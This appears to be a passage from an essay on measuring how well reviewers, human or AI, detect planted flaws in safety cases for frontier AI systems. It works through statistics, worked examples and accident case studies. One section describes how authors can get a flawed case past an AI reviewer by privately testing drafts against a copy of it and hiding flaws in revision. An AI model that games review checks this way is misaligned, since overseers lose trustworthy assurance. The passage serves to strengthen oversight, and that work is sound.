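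If 800 of 1,000 submissions are sound, and reviewers accept 680 of those and 70 of the 200 flawed ones, then 680 of the 750 accepted cases are sound, or 91%. The last column below accounts for chance variation in the two acceptance rates.

| Submissions that are sound | Accepted cases that are sound | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 86% to 94% |
| 50% | 71% | 61% to 79% |
| 20% | 38% | 28% to 49% |

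The reviewers are the same in all three rows. In the first row, much of the 91% is due to developers submitting mostly sound cases. In the last row, an accepted case is more likely to be flawed than sound. This could happen with a new kind of AI system for which nobody yet knows how to make a sound safety case, and reviewers would have to be far better for their acceptance to be trustworthy.

Nobody knows s for frontier AI. A company could estimate it from the share of cases its reviewers accept in ordinary work, which should equal 0.85s + 0.35(1 − s) if they behave as they did in the test. If they accept 75%, s is 80%. If they accept 95%, no value of s fits, because they should accept only 85% even if every case is sound. Chance in the test is unlikely to explain this, since the interval for that 85% ends at about 93%. The reviewers would then probably be more lenient at work than in the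 test, and the table wouldn't apply to them.

Calculations like this can look more trustworthy than they are. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposals for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. They found examples where nine of the proposals gave implausible results, and little evidence that any would work in practice. Most of those techniques combine analysts' judgements about the parts of one argument. The calculation here has the advantage of using measured acceptance rates, but it describes accepted cases as a group, not M's case in particular. It also assumes that reviewers accept cases with real flaws as often as cases with planted ones.

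### How many arguments and reviewers

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. Suppose reviewers see 20 flawed cases and miss none of the flaws. If their true miss rate were 14%, they would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.86^20 is 0.049. So the test can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 flawed cases without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

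Comparing two ways of reviewing takes more still. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this. The standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

reviews needed for each method = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If a new checklist cut the acceptance of flawed cases from 35% to 15%, about 70 reviews of flawed cases with the checklist and 70 without would probably be enough to detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 35% to 25% would take about 325 of each. A company that tries a checklist on 40 flawed cases and sees no significant improvement has learned very little about whether it works.

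All of these figures assume that every review is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the 40 pairs came from only 8 starting arguments, with five different flaws planted in each. If one argument is unusually confusing, reviewers will struggle with all five of its flawed copies. When each argument supplies m copies and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of reviews is:

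n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 40 reviews give only as much information as 40 ÷ 2.2, or about 18, independent reviews. The interval for the acceptance rate of flawed versions widens from 22–50% to about 18–58%. Miller found a bigger effect on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

The usual remedy is to resample whole arguments. A program draws 8 arguments at random from the original 8, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap using all the reviews of the arguments it drew. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Nguyen and colleagues did this with papers that each contained several planted errors. Eight arguments are too few for the method to be reliable, which is another reason to start with more.

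Reusing reviewers causes the same problem. If 20 people each read four documents, one very strict person accounts for four of the 80 decisions. The experimenter should give each reviewer two sound and two flawed versions, all from different pairs, so that a reviewer's strictness affects both acceptance rates equally.

Running an AI reviewer repeatedly on the same arguments only partly makes up for having few arguments. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it six times reduces it by five-ninths. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

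### Adding a second reviewer

A company might require two reviewers to accept a case before the system goes ahead. If each accepts 35% of flawed cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same flawed case 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12% of the time. If their decisions on flawed cases have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

chance that both accept = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers accept about 24% of flawed cases (0.1225 + 0.5 × 0.2275). The second reviewer then stops about a third of the flawed cases that the first accepts, compared with about two-thirds if their decisions were independent.

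Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if they never talk to each other or think alike, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and every reviewer accepts 5% of cases with an easy flaw and 65% of those with a hard one. The average acceptance rate is still 35%. Two reviewers who judge each case separately will both accept about 21% of the flawed cases, nearly all of them with hard flaws.

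Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with their best reviewing system, and each found between 33% and 72% of the planted errors. If the models' misses had been independent, less than 1% of the errors would have escaped all six, but 17% did. Shared weaknesses may explain much of this, though some of the planted errors may not have been real errors. When the researchers checked 40 of them by hand, they judged only 33 clearly valid.

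Adding a second reviewer also increases the share of sound cases rejected. If each reviewer rejects 15% of sound cases, the pair will reject 28% if their decisions are independent and 21% if they correlate at 0.5. When half of the submissions are sound, a case accepted by a single reviewer has about a 71% chance of being sound. If two reviewers accept it, the chance is about 86% with independent decisions and 77% with a correlation of 0.5.

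## What a detection rate shows about real assurance

In the invented test of 40 pairs, reviewers rejected 65% of the flawed arguments and 15% of the sound ones. If half of the cases they see at work are sound, those rates give an accepted case a 71% chance of being sound. But the rates come from planted flaws. Anyone who trusts a real system because these reviewers accepted its safety case is relying on a chain of four assumptions:

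1. Reviewers find native flaws about as often as planted ones.
2. They work the way they did in the test, and will continue to.
3. The flaw shows somewhere in the documents they read.
4. A system with a sound safety case is safe.

### Whether reviewers find native flaws as often

No study has yet compared how well safety case reviewers detect planted flaws and real ones, but there is some evidence from reviews of scientific papers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into papers, and several AI reviewing systems looked for them. Every system did worse on real mistakes than on the planted contradictions. Awkward writing may have made some of the planted ones easier to find. Human raters read 50 of them and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. But real mistakes also include many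 other kinds of error, so the awkwardness may not explain the whole difference.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones, as were the hand-planted software faults that Andrews and colleagues studied, so an experimenter can't just lower every detection rate by a standard amount.

A direct comparison is difficult because it needs a list of native flaws that includes the ones reviewers miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran into this problem with an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers could measure the tool's precision, the share of its complaints that were correct, on native mistakes by checking each complaint in 60 papers it had flagged. To measure its detection rate, the share of mistakes it found, they had to plant 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, so that rate was measured only on planted mistakes.

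Experts can at least check whether planted flaws look like naturally occurring ones. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human judges saw two designs for the same experiment, one original and one with a planted flaw, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. An experimenter could add pairs in which the original design had the flaw and the other copy had been repaired, and ask the judges which flaws were planted. If the judges can't tell, that is some reassurance, but equally natural-looking flaws can still differ in how easy they are to find.

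### Kinds of flaw that nobody planted

A bigger worry is that some native flaws may be of kinds the experimenter never planted. Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, drawing them from a list of 62 categories. The language models found his first set so easily that it was useless for comparing them. To make harder errors, he had to delete things, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. If he had stopped at the first set, he would have reported near-perfect detection without learning how the models handle omissions.

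Suppose that 40% of the fatal flaws in real safety cases are of kinds that were absent from the test, and that reviewers reject only 10% of the cases that have them. They still reject 65% of the rest. Their overall rejection rate for flawed cases is then

0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 10% = 43%

If half of submissions are sound, the chance that an accepted case is sound is 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.57), or 60% instead of 71%. The table gives the results for other shares.

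| Fatal flaws of unplanted kinds | Flawed cases rejected | Accepted cases that are sound, if 50% of submissions are | Accepted cases that are sound, if 80% of submissions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 71% | 91% |
| 20% | 54% | 65% | 88% |
| 40% | 43% | 60% | 86% |
| 60% | 32% | 56% | 83% |

The 10% is low, because reviewers who overlook a flaw completely should still reject the case about 15% of the time, as they do with sound ones. A lower rate makes sense only if the flaw removes something they would have objected to, for instance because the author left out an awkward topic. Using 15% instead of 10% raises the 43% and 60% to 45% and 61%.

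Nobody knows the true share for frontier AI, but an experimenter could estimate it roughly by sorting native flaws from published reviews into the planted kinds and counting those that fit none. For example, the clearest defect in DeepMind's scheming case was a top claim broader than its argument, and none of the six edits to M's case is of that kind. The estimate will probably be too low, because published reviews contain only the flaws that somebody noticed.

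### Whether reviewers keep working as they did in the test

Reviewers may be less careful at work than in the test, as the undercover tests of approval bodies suggest, and they may also lose skill afterwards. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study organisations whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails, and ask how well the staff can detect a given type of error without it.

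Real errors are often too rare to measure this, so Gan and Gan recommend planting some in work that somebody has already verified. They would test people with and without the checker, and count false alarms as well as misses. For example, an organisation could test people who review research written by AI systems by planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test. Gan and Gan note that the result would measure detection of those kinds of error, "not of errors no one thought to seed."

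In their model, an organisation with a better automated checker has less reason to pay for its staff to practise without one. In a simulation, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The organisation with the strongest checker has stopped routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker fails.

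Those numbers follow from the model's assumptions, and real-world evidence is more limited. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI assistance, the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. Because the study was observational, a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

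If M's reviewers had an AI assistant during the test, the measured rate may not apply when the assistant is unavailable, or when it stops working well on a new kind of model without anyone noticing. A rate from two years ago may not apply either. American reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year, and a company could retest its reviewers as often. But by Gan and Gan's calculation, even a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that is precise enough to distinguish people who detect half of the errors from people who detect 90%, but not to detect a gradual loss of skill between tests.

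### Flaws that are not in the document

A seeded-flaw test normally puts the flaw where a reviewer can find it, but a real document may contain no trace of the problem. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe a calculation that NASA used before a space shuttle flight in 2002, which gave a 99% probability that no insulating foam would break off a certain part of the fuel tank. The analysts had left out several flights known to have lost foam, and had treated missing records as proof that no foam had come off. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth after a piece of foam from that part of the tank had hit its wing. Accident investigators later put the chance of losing foam at 10%. Even a reviewer who was excellent at finding flaws could have missed these errors if they had only the 99% figure and its arithmetic.

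Sometimes a reviewer could have found the gap by asking. Two batteries failed on Boeing 787 aircraft in January 2013, after a short circuit in one cell spread to others. The safety assessment had assumed that a short circuit could not spread between cells, but did not state or justify the assumption. Boeing's representatives and the American aviation regulator missed this omission in several reviews.

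An experimenter can extend the test to cover part of this problem. They could give the reviewers of M's case a testing log that doesn't mention a time limit, and offer to supply the raw records of any attempt on request. The records would show every attempt ending at ten minutes. The experimenter would count how many reviewers ask for records, and how many of those notice the time limit. This would measure whether reviewers check the records behind the document, but it wouldn't cover cases where a developer has destroyed the records or never kept them.

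### From a sound argument to a safe system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates whether an argument is logically sound and complete from how probable its top claim is. Suppose M's case states 95% confidence in its top claim, and an accepted case has a 60% chance of being sound. The chance that the case is sound and its top claim is true could then be as low as 57% (0.60 × 0.95).

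That figure is a minimum for the chance that M is safe in the stated use, because M may be safe even if its case is unsound. How much higher the true chance is depends on how many systems with unsound cases are safe anyway, which no test of reviewers can measure. The top claim also covers only the stated use. If the engineers let M update live servers, the claim no longer applies to what M is doing, however good the review was.

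### Why failures count for more than successes

These gaps matter much less when reviewers do badly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of three severities in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Two of its AI reviewers, both tuned for machine-learning papers, found 1.7% and 2.8% of the errors in those papers and missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones. We can conclude that these two are useless for finding errors without knowing how closely the planted errors resemble native ones.

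The strongest systems in the same study found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, which is much stronger evidence in their favour than any score on blatant errors would be. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) makes the same point about a model that scored AI code reviews. The researchers tested the model with invented claims about the code, and it caught all of them. But the claims mentioned things that did not exist, so the model could catch them without reading the code closely. The researchers concluded that "a seed calibrates only up to its own difficulty."

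Suppose a company thinks its review process is equally likely to be good or poor. A good process would reject 95% of arguments with an easy fatal flaw and 80% of those with a hard one. A poor process would reject 85% and 20%. The company tests it with ten easy flaws:

- If reviewers reject all ten arguments, the chance that the process is good rises from 50% to only 75%, because a poor process would also reject all ten about 20% of the time.
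- If reviewers accept four of the ten, the chance that it is good falls to about 2%. A good process would accept exactly four about once in a thousand tests, and a poor one about once in 25.

Graydon and Holloway apply the same logic to methods for calculating confidence in an argument. A single counterexample can cast doubt on a method, but getting a plausible answer in one example isn't enough to show that the method is trustworthy.

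A failure is only this damaging if experts confirmed before the test that the flaws were fatal and possible to find. Otherwise a company that dislikes its result can dispute either point.

### Authors who can practise on the reviewer

So far, each author has written one argument and submitted it. If the reviewer is an AI model, an author may be able to run a copy of it privately and submit only a draft that passes. Suppose an author writes five flawed drafts, and the copy accepts each independently with 35% probability. The chance that it rejects all five is 0.65^5, or 12%, so at least one passes 88% of the time.

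Authors with sound arguments can do this too, and nearly all of them will get a draft through. If half of the authors have sound arguments, an accepted case is then sound only 53% of the time, so acceptance gives almost no information about soundness, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

Real drafts are less independent than this, because all five describe the same system and evidence and probably contain the same flaw. A reviewer that notices the ten-minute limit in one draft of M's case will probably notice it in the next. In the example of two reviewers, easy flaws pass 5% of the time and hard flaws pass 65% of the time. With that mix, the chance that at least one of five drafts passes is 61%.

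However, authors read the reviewer's objections and change whatever it objected to, so their revisions aren't random. M's safety team might respond to a complaint about the time limit by running the tests again without one, which fixes the flaw. It might instead move the limit to an appendix, or write that each attempt had "the standard length," which only hides the flaw. Even if a team honestly answers every objection until none are left, any flaws that remain are ones this reviewer tends to miss.

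The 35% came from arguments that nobody had revised in this way. The acceptance rate for revised arguments could be far higher. To measure it, the experimenter could give some flawed arguments to a separate team, which would revise them for a fixed number of rounds against a copy of the reviewer without removing the flaw. The final drafts would then go into the test. In real reviews, the company can let authors practise on one model and use a second model, which they can't access, to make the decision. It should also require authors to disclose how many drafts they tried.

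People can do much the same thing without a model. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until it comes out well. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested whether the cement seal in the well was holding. Pressure rose in the drill pipe when it should have stayed flat. The crew explained this away, repeated the test on a different pipe, and took the result as a pass.

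A deliberate attacker is worse still because, as Gan and Gan point out, they can choose errors outside the tested classes and make many attempts. Even a reviewer that rejects 99% of flawed drafts has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 independent flawed drafts, and an automated author could produce 100 in an afternoon.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander describe a more general failure, which they call probative blindness. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems." The makers of the 787's batteries, for example, CT-scanned every battery to look for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either. When they took apart batteries that had been in use, they found many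 defects.

Rae and Alexander's account requires three things: a specific safety activity, a belief that it provides new information about safety, and no change in what the organisation believes as a result. The third is hard to interpret on its own, because an honest inspection of a good battery also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. To get round this, Rae and Alexander studied four accidents, including the loss of Columbia and Deepwater Horizon, because people can tell in hindsight what there was to find. Since they chose cases that ended badly, they can't say how common the problem is elsewhere, and they present their explanations of it as cautious hypotheses.

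A seeded flaw provides the missing information without an accident. Putting a battery with a known wrinkle through the scanner would have shown the makers on the first day that the inspection was worthless. Rae and Alexander write that regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. A seeded-flaw test checks that assumption for safety case review.

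But the test is itself a safety activity, so it can also suffer from probative blindness. Suppose M's company runs it every year with the same twenty easy flaws. The reviewers reject 95% of the flawed cases, a manager records that the requirement has been met, and nothing else happens. Several of the conditions that Rae and Alexander associate with probative blindness would then be present. The company already believes that its reviewers are good, it cares more about having done the test than about the result, and a bad result would be disruptive because it would cast doubt on every case the reviewers had accepted.

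A detection rate can also gain authority as people reuse it. The battery maker's optimistic figures went into an analysis by its customer Thales. That analysis went into Boeing's, which went to the regulator, and each use seemed to endorse the one before. A detection rate could likewise pass from a test report to a safety case to a regulator, losing a few qualifications at each step.

The company can guard against this by deciding before the test what it will do if the result is bad. For example, it might commit to reviewing its last ten accepted cases again if reviewers accept more than a fifth of the flawed arguments. If nobody will agree to any such commitment, the test probably serves only to reassure. The experimenter should also replace flaws that everyone catches with harder ones, because a test that reviewers always pass no longer provides information.

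### The case for measuring anyway

A detection rate is still worth publishing, because the alternative is usually to rely on the reviewers' reputation or confidence, and there is even less reason to trust those. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence that safety cases bring any benefit, and add that the same is true of most safety activities because their effects are so hard to measure. They think the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how.

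Seeded-flaw tests are well suited to comparing two ways of reviewing. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody will pay to run a whole safety process twice on one system to compare two methods. Reviewing the same document twice is much cheaper. To choose between the two ways of reviewing, a company only needs the one that does better on planted flaws to do better on native ones too. It doesn't need to know what share of native flaws either would catch. If native flaws are twice as hard to find with either method, the absolute rates are badly wrong but the choice is still right. For the same reason, mutants in software testing are more reliable for comparing test suites than for measuring a suite's absolute detection rate.

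This is a weaker assumption, but it can still fail. Suppose reviewers with a new checklist reject 80% of cases with flaws of the planted kinds and 10% of those with other kinds. Reviewers without it look for a wider range of flaws, and reject 65% and 40% respectively. The checklist's users score higher on the test. But if 40% of real flaws are of other kinds, they reject 52% of flawed cases overall, compared with 55% for the others. The ranking reverses once unplanted kinds make up more than a third of real flaws. A reversal is most likely when the same people wrote the checklist and chose the flaws.

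Results may also depend on the setting. Habli and colleagues warn that studies of safety methods often ignore the type of system and the organisation around it, both of which can change the outcome. A method that works best for a pain-relief pump's safety case may not work best for M's.

### Checks that would strengthen the inference

An experimenter can hold back whole classes of flaw until the test. Of the six edits to M's case, four could appear in the training, the checklist and the AI reviewer's practice cases, while the other two appear only in the test. If reviewers reject 65% of cases with the familiar kinds of flaw and 50% of those with the new kinds, the experimenter can replace the guess of 10% with the measured 50%. If 40% of real flaws are of unplanted kinds, the overall rejection rate would then be 59% instead of 43%. This is still optimistic, because somebody thought of the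 held-back classes too. It helps if a separate team chooses them, preferably people who have worked on a different type of system.

A second check is to see whether the reviewers who do best on planted flaws also do best on native ones. The native flaws could come from external reviews, or from real cases whose authors later corrected them, as long as the reviewers haven't seen the corrections. Suppose six ways of reviewing, ranked from 1 to 6 on planted flaws, come out as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 on native flaws. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement from the differences in rank, d, for n methods:

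1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.89

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. If the two rankings were unrelated, agreement this close would occur about 2% of the time. With only three methods, identical rankings would occur by chance one time in six, so the check needs a fair number of methods or reviewers. A high correlation would support using planted flaws to choose between methods. It wouldn't show that detection rates are the same for real mistakes, since every method in *Beyond Imitation* could have kept its rank while doing worse on them.

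The company can also follow the cases it has accepted. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should stay in use from the start of development until the system is retired, and that safety evaluation should continue after release. So people will keep reading accepted cases, and some will find flaws. Suppose the company has accepted 50 cases and believes that 80% of submissions are sound. Based on the detection test, it would expect about 9% of the accepted cases, or four or five, to have a fatal flaw. If engineers later find fatal flaws in 12, that estimate was almost certainly too low. The company should check whether those 12 flaws are of kinds it had planted. If they are, reviewers are probably less careful at work than in the test, or the planted flaws were too easy. If they aren't, the next test needs new kinds of flaw.

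If engineers find only two, that might just mean few people looked. A better approach is to pick some accepted cases at random and give each to several experts with plenty of time and access to the raw records. The experts should also examine some rejected cases, mixed in with the accepted ones, without seeing the original decisions. The company could then estimate how often its reviewers reject cases with native flaws that a much more thorough review can find, and compare that figure directly with the 65%.
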